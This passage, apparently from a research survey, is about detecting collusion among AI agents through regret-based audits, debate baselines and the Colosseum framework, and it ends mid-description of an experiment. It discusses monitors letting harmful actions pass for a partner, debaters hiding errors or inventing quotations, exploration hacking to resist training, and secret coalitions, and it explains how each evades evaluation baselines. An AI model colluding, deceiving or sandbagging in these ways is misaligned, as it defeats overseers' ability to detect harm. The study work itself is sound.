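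Hartline and colleagues' most general argument is that an audit can judge only what happened in one run, not the algorithm's nature. Suppose a seller secretly flips a coin before the first round and then runs either a competitive algorithm or a collusive one for good. An auditor would like to know the regret of the whole procedure, averaged over both outcomes. But the record comes from only one of the algorithms, so the estimate converges to that algorithm's regret, however much data the auditor collects. Hartline and colleagues therefore call their definition consequentialist, and they would not flag the seller if the competitive algorithm ran, even if they knew about the coin. This is a serious limit for AI systems, because an agent that colludes only under rare conditions will pass every audit until those conditions arise.

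### High prices between sellers that optimize well

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, challenge economists' common view that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to optimize. They study two sellers with no costs and a buyer who always buys from the cheaper one at any price up to 1, so the competitive price is close to 0 and the monopoly price is 1. One seller, the learner, commits to an algorithm whose regret vanishes. The other, the optimizer, then chooses its strategy knowing that the learner will adapt to it.

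The optimizer can do well without reacting to the learner. Suppose it draws its price at random in every round. The price is above p with probability 0.37/p, for any p between 0.37 and 1, and is exactly 1 in 37 percent of draws. A learner that charges any p in that range sells with probability 0.37/p, so it earns 0.37 on average. A tiny adjustment to the odds makes a price just below 1 the best choice, and the learner settles there. It then sells only when the optimizer draws 1. The optimizer makes the other sales, at lower prices, and also earns about 0.37. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, which matches the paper's numerical results.

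Neither seller makes a threat, because the optimizer's prices do not depend on anything the learner does. The learner has no calibrated regret, so an auditor who tested only the learner would find nothing wrong, even though buyers paid three quarters of the monopoly price.

The optimizer's own regret is high, however. With the learner's prices held fixed just below 1, the optimizer could have undercut them every time and earned nearly 1 per round instead of 0.37. It doesn't do this because the learner would respond by lowering its prices. Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would therefore catch the optimizer, and that prices cannot stay above the competitive level if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret. This reply is convincing if the regulator can audit every agent in the market, but less so if it can't audit some of them.

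### Incompetence and collusion

Like low regret, high regret does not settle whether firms colluded. In most of Lee's all-GPT markets, prices drifted to around 3.00. A single firm that cut its price to about 1.79 there would have earned about 0.54 per period instead of 0.034, so each firm's regret was roughly 0.51, more than three times that of a firm in a perfect cartel at the monopoly price. Ranking by regret therefore makes firms that followed one another into unprofitable prices look far more suspicious than a cartel that maximizes its profits.

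Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers who optimize badly will fail the test. They do not consider this a serious problem because good pricing algorithms are readily available, and a firm that wants to make money has no legitimate reason to use a bad one. This is a fair answer for a regulator deciding which pricing software to allow, but it does not help a researcher who wants to know whether two language models are working together, since the models may make mistakes independently.

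Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, distinguishes non-competitive behaviour from collusion. In some markets, a seller can commit to a high price, its rivals respond with fairly high prices, and all of them earn more. Whether that is collusion is open to dispute, and the data cannot distinguish this seller from one that picked a high price without knowing whether it was any good. Hartline calls both sellers non-competitive and uses "competitive" only for sellers whose calibrated regret vanishes. He argues that competitive behaviour is never collusive, but does not claim that non-competitive behaviour always is. A failed audit thus shows that a seller did not respond well to its market, but establishing collusion takes further evidence.

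### Information that learning creates

Regulators could set a stricter standard by requiring that algorithms exchange no useful information, even implicitly. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) argues that competent learners cannot always meet this standard. It defines an information-value-free equilibrium as a correlated equilibrium in which each player could do just as well with some single fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium has this property.

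Their argument starts from a player with three actions whose payoffs change halfway through 100 rounds.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–50 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Rounds 51–100 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A player that avoids calibrated regret at every stage has to choose A for the first 50 rounds, earning 25, because it cannot know that the payoffs will change. Afterwards it can play A for at most 25 more rounds, because with any more it would have done better to replace every A with C. It has to play B in the remaining rounds, of which there are at least 25. It earns at least 25 in total, while no single action played throughout would have earned more than 0. The player profits because its choices have come to track its environment.

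Hartline and colleagues prove that, in some games, the choices of any learner without calibrated regret become correlated with those of another learner that shifts its behaviour gradually. The correlation benefits at least one of them, although neither sends a message. They conclude that a blanket ban on implicit information exchange would also ban good learning algorithms, and they count the result as evidence against using Nash equilibrium as the competitive standard.

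The proof relies on specially constructed games, and the Nash baseline is still attainable in many ordinary markets. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, prove that a large class of learning algorithms reaches the Nash price or one next to it in several standard pricing models. In their experiments, prices stayed high only when a few sellers all used the same version of certain algorithms, and mixing different algorithms quickly brought prices down. However, the guarantee depends on the structure of price competition and does not automatically extend to agents that share an open-ended task.

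### What the test needs from a monitor

To calculate a monitor's regret, an evaluator needs a stated reward, the verdicts the monitor could have given (usually pass or flag) and the payoff of each verdict for each action. The payoffs are easy to find in a test where the evaluator knows which actions are harmful. In live use, nobody knows how many of the passed actions are harmful, but the evaluator can estimate the number by sending a random 2 percent of them to a human reviewer and counting each harmful one as 50. This works like the pricing audit, but the monitor doesn't have to give random verdicts.

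Choosing the reward is the difficult part. The table shows the total calibrated regret of three monitors under three possible rewards, for 1,000 actions of which 100 are harmful. None of the monitors ever raises a false alarm.

| Monitor | Harmful actions missed | Regret if every alarm costs 1 | Regret if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | Regret if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
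| Passes everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Catches 70 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches all 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If monitors are rewarded for raising few alarms, one that passes everything has zero regret, and the perfect monitor has the most regret of the three. Penalizing misses corrects the ranking, but only narrowly. When the penalty for a false alarm is 1, the monitor that passes everything loses 1,000 and would have lost 900 by flagging everything, so its regret is 100. When the penalty is 1.2, flagging everything would have lost 1,080, so its regret falls to zero. An evaluator who does not know the monitor's true reward and assumes the one most favorable to it, as the pricing audit does with costs, would clear a monitor that never flags anything.

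A regret baseline can also miss deliberate collusion. The monitor that catches 70 harmful actions has no regret under either reward that penalizes misses, even if it recognized the other 30 and let them through for a partner. Those 30 are among the 930 actions it passed, and the alternative of flagging all 930 would have caused 900 false alarms. With only two verdicts, a monitor reveals very little of what it knows, whereas a seller reveals more by charging different prices. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in markets, where a seller can pass the audit by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

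Dividing actions into finer groups can reveal better options that the monitor passed up. Hartline mentions a contextual form of calibrated regret, in which the replacement can depend on the signal an agent received as well as on its choice. Suppose that all 30 missed actions came from one model, which produced 150 of the 930 actions that passed. If a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, flagging those 150 would have cost 120 instead of 300, so the monitor's regret rises from 0 to 180. But a blind spot shared by the two models would produce the same regret, so the evaluator still has to find out whether the monitor could have recognized the harmful actions.

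Debaters are easier to test in one respect, because the rules of a debate give them a reward for winning. A debater that knows of a flaw in its opponent's argument but doesn't point it out has passed up a better chance of winning.

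## Baselines for debate, where one side's gain is the other's loss

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate and hoped that the reward for winning would keep debaters honest, because each can win only at the other's expense. Their argument depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. For example, a traveller might ask two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only this last point, rather than everything about the two places. A debater who recommends a bad destination gives the other an easy way to win. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the Nash equilibrium.

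Repetition can let firms in a market all gain by colluding, but it doesn't let two debaters both gain. Debaters who meet a thousand times have a thousand wins to divide, however they behave, so one who gives up a win today in return for one tomorrow ends up with the same number of wins.

The protection disappears if the rules let both sides gain or lose together. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but nobody can define honesty in advance, so the two could collude on lies that fit together. A smaller rule change can also discourage debaters from pointing out flaws. In an example from *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a debater notices a flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percent but would also create a 10 percent chance of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if a confused judge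 declares a draw, but does better to keep quiet if confusion makes both sides lose.

Opposed rewards also don't guarantee opposed goals. *AI safety via debate* acknowledges that a debater could hack the software so that both sides win every time. A commenter on the non-zero-sum post adds that two debaters might learn different stand-ins for winning during training, then work together towards an outcome that satisfies both.

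### Zero divided by zero

Each debater's expected reward is its chance of winning. Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer and Bob knows where the error is.

| | Alice's reward | Bob's reward | Joint reward | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob exposes the error | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 90% |
| Bob keeps quiet | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |

The joint reward is 1 when the debaters compete, 1 when they cooperate fully, and 1 in whatever debate an evaluator happens to observe. The collusion index is therefore

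Δ = (1 − 1) / (1 − 1) = 0 / 0

An index of 0 would mean that the debaters competed, but 0/0 has no value at all. The harm appears only in the last column, so an evaluator has to measure it there:

loss to the judge = accuracy if the debaters had competed − observed accuracy

Observed accuracy is easy to measure on questions with known answers. The accuracy that real competition would have produced is the missing baseline.

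Known answers also allow a scale with two fixed ends, like the one for markets. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model to play both roles in debates about mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticizes it, and a weaker Gemini model votes eight times on whether Alice should win. Alice's basic reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. Alice's solutions peaked at 72.6 percent correct when she trained with the same judge but no critic, 74.7 percent with debate, and 77.3 percent when an answer key replaced the judge. Debate thus closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45 percent, of the gap between the two ends. This measures how much the critic helped, but not how much more a critic that tried harder would have helped.

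Even perfectly accurate verdicts would not rule out every harm. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can influence the judge's other beliefs by choosing which arguments to make for a correct verdict.

### Four candidates for the missing accuracy

Researchers compare debate with several other arrangements, and each could stand in for the accuracy that competition would have produced.

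| Baseline | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | Judge and question | Nobody advises the judge |
| Consultancy | Judge, question and one adviser | The adviser has no opponent |
| Double consultancy | Judge, question and two advisers with opposing answers | Neither adviser sees the other's arguments |
| Honest equilibrium play | Judge, question and rules | Both debaters play their best strategies |

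The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave weak AI judges 620 expert-level exam questions. They kept only questions that exactly one of two stronger models had answered correctly. In the debate condition, each model defended its own answer for up to five turns. In another, the two models worked together to find the point on which they disagreed, and changed their answers if persuaded.

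| Condition | Judge's accuracy | Debate compared with this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 19.6% | +29.6 points |
| Debate | 49.2% | |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% | −7.8 points |
| Two advisers working together | 62.1% | −12.9 points |

Debate looks very useful next to the unaided judge and harmful next to double consultancy. The first comparison is too generous to debate, because the unaided judge had to choose among all the options in the exam, whereas judges who read the debates chose between two answers, one of them correct. Tossing a coin between the two would have scored 50 percent on average, slightly more than those judges scored.

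The cooperating advisers produced the best accuracy, but they would be a risky baseline. They ended in agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of the remaining errors therefore occurred when advisers trying to find the right answer agreed on a wrong one. Two advisers who wanted to mislead such a judge would only have to give the same wrong answer. The advantage of cooperation also depended on the judge. It was 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate did better with stronger ones.

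### Why one adviser makes a poor standard

Consultancy goes back to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. The judge's accuracy is

½ × (accuracy when the adviser is right) + ½ × (accuracy when the adviser is wrong)

If an adviser argues for the right answer half the time and persuades the judge 90 percent of the time on either side, the judge's accuracy is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1, or 50 percent. The judge is more accurate when the adviser argues badly for wrong answers. In the 2023 experiments, judges scored 84 percent with human debaters and 74 percent with a single human adviser. They scored 78 percent with AI debaters and 80 percent with a single AI adviser, partly because the AI advisers of the time argued unconvincingly for wrong answers.

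*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. The baseline also gets weaker as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites evidence that judges agree more often with stronger advisers and become less accurate as a result. Staying above the baseline would then become increasingly easy for colluding debaters.

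Some studies ask judges for an answer before they read anything, to get an unaided baseline for the same people and questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after a consultation with one adviser. Accuracy after debate was about 7 points higher than that of the judges' own earlier answers and about 10 points higher than accuracy after consultation.

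Double consultancy is a better baseline for detecting collusion because the judge still hears both sides. It removes only the exchange between them, which is where debaters could hold back. If debaters agreed not to attack each other, the judge's accuracy should fall to about the level of double consultancy, and it should fall further if they actively misled the judge.

Collusion would leave judges no more accurate with debate than with double consultancy, but so could poor debating between honest debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), accuracy with double consultancy was already close to the 77 percent that judges reached with debate. Either the debaters were not refuting each other effectively or the judge could not use their refutations.

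All these comparisons depend on the judge's instructions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) varied the judge's size and prompt. Scores with debate stayed within 0.014 of one another on a scale from 0 to 1, while scores with consultancy changed with both. An unusually low consultancy score had inflated debate's original advantage.

### What honest play would achieve

Honest equilibrium play is the closest counterpart to the competitive price, because a researcher can derive it from the rules. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a set of rules succeeds if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Under such rules the baseline is close to 100 percent accuracy, so nearly every wrong verdict counts as a shortfall.

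*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents rules that yield a more specific prediction. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds that Alice counts as support. The chance that Alice misdescribed it is at least (1/6) / (2/3), or 1/4. The debate then moves to that paper, and after a fixed number of steps a human checks whatever claim is left.

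If one step is enough, an honest Bob should catch a false claim of this kind in at least a quarter of debates. Over eleven debates on the same claim, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 96 percent. If Bob exposed Alice in only 5 of 100 such debates, Bob would be falling well short of honest play, and the evaluator could conclude this without knowing Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues prove that, under their rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Under the earlier prover-estimator rules, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's.

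The prediction assumes that the human judges the final claims correctly and that the argument doesn't hinge on a few details. If Alice said that 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, one error would overturn her argument, so Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let Bob object to such an argument, and Alice then loses. Each additional step also lowers the guaranteed chance of catching Alice in a single debate, which is only 1 in 64 with three steps like the one above.

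Other rules can make dishonesty the equilibrium. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses AI systems that know which of two answers is true. They choose an answer in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer. Otherwise they argue, and in effect the answer with more supporters wins. Ties go to the true answer because it is slightly easier to defend. The human then picks one supporter of the winning answer at random. Every system mainly wants to be picked, but also very slightly prefers the human to be wrong.

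Two systems both tell the truth, but when a third is added, all of them lie. If the first told the truth, the second could lie and expect the third to join it, because the third would share the win with one other system whichever side it took and slightly prefers to lie. The first would then lose, so it lies from the start and the others follow. The human hears the same wrong answer from all three systems even though they made no agreement, and an equilibrium baseline would show no collusion.

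Two debating systems will both give the wrong answer if the truth is slightly harder to defend, even if they slightly prefer the human to be right. Honest play is therefore a safe baseline only when someone has shown that honesty wins under the debate's rules.

### When the judge is the weak link

Low accuracy may also come from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges of debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The AI judges in the table had no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

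| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

The improvements for humans and GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant, and the other two changes were not. The debaters were the same model with the same instructions throughout, and other judges learned from them, but an evaluator who had only Gemma's results might conclude that the debaters had worked together to mislead Gemma. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent, after it heard a single adviser, which had no other adviser to collude with.

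The human result also needs some caution, because the people started below 50 percent on a question with two options and would have gained almost 9 points by tossing a coin after the debate. Still, people who talked to a single adviser did not improve, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened a judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made its verdicts much less accurate. One debater, Bob, learned to bluff by inventing quotations and accusing the other, Alice, of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism recovered part of the lost accuracy. The verdicts got worse because one debater exploited the judge at the other's expense, which is the opposite of collusion.

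Debaters can also seem to hold back when they are not colluding. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that models were less persuasive when they defended a position they had not favoured beforehand. When debaters took turns, the judge also tended to prefer whoever spoke second. A debater that spoke first and defended a position it had not favoured could therefore appear to be losing on purpose.

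An evaluator can separate some of these causes by giving the same transcripts to a better judge. If accuracy recovers, the debaters probably supplied what the judge needed, and if it doesn't, they may have left something out. But the better judge must not already know the answers, or it will score well even on a transcript that conceals the decisive fact.

### What a silent debater gives up

Measuring regret is another way to tell a weak judge from colluding debaters. In the earlier example, Bob earns 0.1 by keeping quiet and could have earned 0.9 by exposing Alice's error. His regret is the difference, 0.8, even though the debaters' joint reward is the same either way. If the judge would not have understood the error, speaking up would have gained Bob nothing and his regret would be close to zero. Low accuracy therefore points to a weak judge when regret is low. When regret is high, the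 debaters may be colluding or may simply have missed the better argument.

This reasoning supports using debate in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The safety case's first claim is that training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium. Two debaters that protect each other's errors are not at an equilibrium, because either could earn more reward by exposing the other. Training that rewards winning should therefore lead them to expose each other's errors instead.

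Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. They instructed Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to lead a weakened judge to the wrong conclusion. At first, Bob often missed blatant errors or conceded to flawed mathematics, much as a colluding partner might. During training, Alice abandoned the instruction and solved the problems, reaching roughly the same peak accuracy as without it. Bob stayed dishonest and kept inventing errors because the weak judge believed them. The test was mild, since a prompt instruction is probably easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

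The weak point is that training can reinforce only what a debater tries. If Bob would point out a certain kind of flaw once in 100,000 debates, there is about a 90 percent chance that he never does so in a training run of 10,000 debates. A model might also avoid the move deliberately to keep training from reinforcing it, which researchers call exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models fine-tuned to underperform in this way can resist later training. It also found that current frontier models sometimes reason about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about how they are being trained.

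Buhl and colleagues therefore want evidence that no large reward remains unexplored. They propose training Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob had little left to gain. But Bob may keep avoiding the winning move during the extra training, in which case Alice's reward would hardly fall even though Bob had more to gain. They also propose sampling many replies from a trusted model and seeing how much better the best one does. This does not rely on Bob's cooperation, but a weaker trusted model may fail to find a flaw that Bob could see. Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to obtain a robust guarantee.

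Even a debater that explores every option may find that telling the truth doesn't increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues showed that Bob could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but Bob made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A debater that knows about an error and says nothing may have learned that pointing it out would not persuade this judge.

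### When competition itself does the damage

The most competitive debate may not be harmless, even though collusion means too little competition, as *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) suggests. In the study, groups of AI models discussed a task over several rounds, with or without a prompt that called the discussion a zero-sum game and threatened to remove the loser from the platform. The table shows the results for a group of four: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.

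| Measure | Ordinary debate | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on difficult search questions | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Factual accuracy of research proposals | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Factual accuracy of persuasive essays | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Persuasive essays that drifted off topic | 14.7% | 80.7% |

Under threat, the models exaggerated the merits of their own proposals, used more inflammatory language and attacked one another. Adding a neutral judge that commented on every round raised the factual accuracy of the essays to 0.36, still well below that of the ordinary debate, but reduced accuracy on the search questions to 0.10.

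The competition in this experiment came from a prompt. The models did not train against one another, and the basic version had no judge who could reward a good rebuttal. The results therefore don't contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found that training with an opponent helped. But their debates also needed a word limit. Without one, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) lists further failures in debate transcripts, including false evidence and overconfident claims. Debaters also repeated each other's arguments almost word for word, which an observer could easily mistake for coordination.

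Suppose an evaluator used the threatened group's essays, which had a factual accuracy of 0.26, as the baseline. A group that colluded to mislead its readers and lowered accuracy from 0.50 to 0.30 would still score above the baseline, and the evaluator would record no harm.

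## Design baselines: what was the system built to achieve?

A design baseline measures agents against the purpose of their system. The evaluator writes down what the agents should achieve together, works out how well they could have done, and counts any shortfall as harm. Agents that run a software team or a hospital schedule, unlike those in a debate, are meant to cooperate, and if they start competing with each other, the system has already failed. Comparing them with self-interested competitors would make the behaviour their designers wanted to avoid seem acceptable.

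An equilibrium can be a poor standard even for agents that share a goal. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, describe two robots that head for the same location and must decide separately which of them should have it. The pair finishes in 5 steps if both name the second robot, but needs 8 if both name the first, because the second must then make a long detour. Both agreements are Nash equilibria. If only one robot changed its choice, the two would clash or leave the location empty, and the game penalizes either outcome more than the detour. The 8-step plan can therefore meet an equilibrium baseline, even though it takes 3 steps more than the system needs to achieve what it was designed to do.

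### Scoring a team against its best possible result

Colosseum, the auditing framework by Nakamura and colleagues, is the most developed example of this approach. It expresses each task as a distributed constraint optimization problem, which consists of a set of agents, a set of decisions that each belong to one agent, and a list of options for every decision. Several scoring functions each depend on some of the decisions, and the team's score is their sum:

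F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

where x is the full set of choices. In a meeting-scheduling task, for example, each agent picks a time for the person it represents, and a function for each pair of people rewards matching times. Each agent knows only the part of the problem that concerns it, so the agents talk first and then commit to their choices. They choose only once, which makes it easier to trace a loss to a particular agent.

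The cooperative optimum, x*, is the set of choices with the highest score. A coalition of at least two agents is Δ-collusive if

F(x*) − F(x̃) ≥ Δ

where x̃ combines the coalition's choices with those of everyone else, and Δ is a positive threshold that the evaluator sets. Nakamura and colleagues call the left-hand side overall regret, and usually report it as a share of the best possible score.

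This number shows how much the team lost but not who came out ahead. For that they calculate each agent's regret with the others' choices held fixed, as in the regret baselines for markets, and average it over each side:

coalition advantage = mean regret outside the coalition − mean regret inside it

A positive value means that the coalition's members chose better for themselves than the other agents did.

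### A worked example with three agents

Suppose three agents, Ana, Ben and Cara, each choose one of four tasks in a software project. The table shows the reward each agent earns for each task. If two agents choose the same task, both earn nothing.

| | Code | Test | Review | Docs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Ben | 9 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Cara | 5 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The team reaches the best possible total, 24, if Ana codes, Ben tests and Cara reviews. The next table compares that plan with four other ways the project could go. Ben and Cara are the suspected coalition throughout.

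| Run | Ana | Ben | Cara | Total | Shortfall from optimum | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | Code, 10 | Test, 8 | Review, 6 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary run | Code, 10 | Docs, 4 | Review, 6 | 20 | 4 | −2.5 |
| Steered run | Docs, 2 | Code, 9 | Test, 7 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Quiet swap | Review, 8 | Code, 9 | Test, 7 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision | Code, 0 | Code, 0 | Review, 6 | 6 | 18 | 1.5 |

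In the steered run, Ben and Cara privately agree to take the code and the tests, and persuade Ana to write the documentation. The total is 18, so overall regret is 6, or 25 percent of the optimum. Ana could have taken the review, which was still free, and earned 8 instead of 2, so Ana's regret is 6. Ben and Cara could not have done better on any free task, so their regret is 0 and the coalition advantage is 6 − 0 = 6. This exceeds the threshold of 5, so Ben and Cara are Δ-collusive.

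In the collision, Ana and Ben both choose the code without any agreement. Ana could have earned 6 from the tests and Ben 8, and Cara would have earned 1 more from the tests than from the review. The coalition advantage is 6 − (8 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The shortfall is three times that of the steered run, and the suspected coalition appears to have gained, although nobody colluded.

### When nobody knows the optimum

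A computer can find the best plan for three agents and four tasks by trying every combination. That is impossible for many real systems, so in practice Nakamura and colleagues interpret x* as the result of nominal operation rather than as the best plan. This could be, for instance, what the same agents achieve under the same rules when they do not collude.

If the ordinary run in the example represents nominal operation, the reference score drops from 24 to 20. The steered run then falls short by 2 instead of 6, so with a threshold of 5 it no longer counts as collusive, even though Ben and Cara's behaviour hasn't changed. Lowering the threshold to 2 would flag the steered run again, but that threshold would also flag the ordinary run when measured against the true optimum.

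The distance from the optimum measures everything that went wrong, while the distance from nominal operation measures only what got worse than usual. An evaluator who knows the optimum can report both. The steered run has an overall regret of 6 and the ordinary run has 4, so the steered run's shortfall from nominal operation is 6 − 4 = 2.

Real data can show a much wider gap. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which describes the software Colosseum runs on, suggests using either optimal or attack-free solutions as the reference. In its meeting-scheduling task, teams of GPT-4.1-mini agents averaged 81.8 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible schedule) to 100 (the best). Adding one adversarial agent reduced the average to 81.7. The attacked teams were therefore 18.3 points short of the optimum but only 0.1 points short of the attack-free teams.

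The smaller figure is a fairer estimate of the attacker's effect, but it is hard to measure. The attack-free scores varied by about 9 points in either direction, so a difference of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. Even three rounds of poisoned messages lowered the average by only 2.7 points.

Nominal operation also has to be free of collusion, but the evaluator is often trying to find out whether it is. Agents that routinely favour one another will do so in the reference run too, and their usual behaviour becomes the standard. An unlucky reference run has a similar effect. If the evaluator had used the collision, with its total of 6, as the reference, the steered run would have looked 12 points better than normal.

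A third option is to use the result a single agent achieves when given the whole task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served a different user with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one task, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved 64 percent. The teams' shortfall was therefore 70 percentage points measured against the optimum, but 34 measured against the coordinator.

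A coordinator is attractive as a reference because it has no partner to collude with. But it also sees every user's request, so it avoids misunderstandings that an honest team might have. Teams can also outperform it. In a task about booking urgent clinic appointments, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. A coalition in such a team could lower the success rate by 11 percentage points without taking it below this baseline.

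### How far teams fall short without a coalition

Incompetence and deliberate harm look the same when results are compared with the best possible result. The table shows how far several groups of agents fell short of it in experiments where nobody had planted a coalition.

| Task and model | Best possible | Achieved | Distance from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots sharing out destinations, Gemma 4 E4B | 13.17 steps | 13.74 steps | 4% more steps |
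| Robots sharing out destinations, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.17 steps | 17.36 steps | 32% more steps |
| Jobs on two servers, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 jobs | 6 jobs | 25% fewer jobs |
| Shared computing budget, Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30% | 70% less value |
| Shared computing budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 12% | 88% less value |

Sinishaw and colleagues tested both groups of robots on the same 100 maps with the same rules, so the choice of model accounts for the difference in their results. Robots that followed a simple rule of going to the nearest goal needed 16.11 steps, fewer than the Llama robots needed. An evaluator who based the threshold on the better model's result would have accused the worse model of collusion.

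In the budget task, much of the loss came from agents that did nothing. Paliskara and colleagues found that the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. A fixed threshold for measuring collusion in a swarm would therefore make large groups look more collusive than small ones.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows why coalition advantage matters in identifying collusion, because its agents all made the same choice and completed fewer jobs as a group than they could have. Each agent had one job to finish before a deadline. The researchers scripted the early rounds so that nine jobs remained in the last round, when one server could process six jobs and the other could process two. The agents could not send messages, but all had read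 the same record showing that the larger server had recovered from a failure. In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose the larger server, so they completed six jobs instead of a possible eight and left the smaller server idle.

Each agent had a 6 in 9 chance of finishing its job and would have been certain to finish it on the other server, so its regret was one third of a job. Because this is the same for all nine agents, the coalition advantage is exactly 0 whichever agents the evaluator suspects. Overall regret includes the two lost jobs as harm, but coalition advantage correctly shows no sign that some agents gained at the others' expense. A common cause cancels out only if it affects every agent equally. A hard task that fell to one agent by chance would still create a difference between the suspected agents and the rest.

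### Nineteen models and a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues used these measures to test whether models collude when they get the opportunity. In their main experiment, agents divide up the tasks of a software project, much as Ana, Ben and Cara did, but with different skills, costs and available hours. There were three conditions:

- In the control, all the agents shared one public channel.
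- In the unprompted condition, two agents chosen at random also had a private channel. The instructions described it in the same neutral way as the public one and didn't mention collusion.
- In the prompted condition, the instructions told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximize its joint reward.

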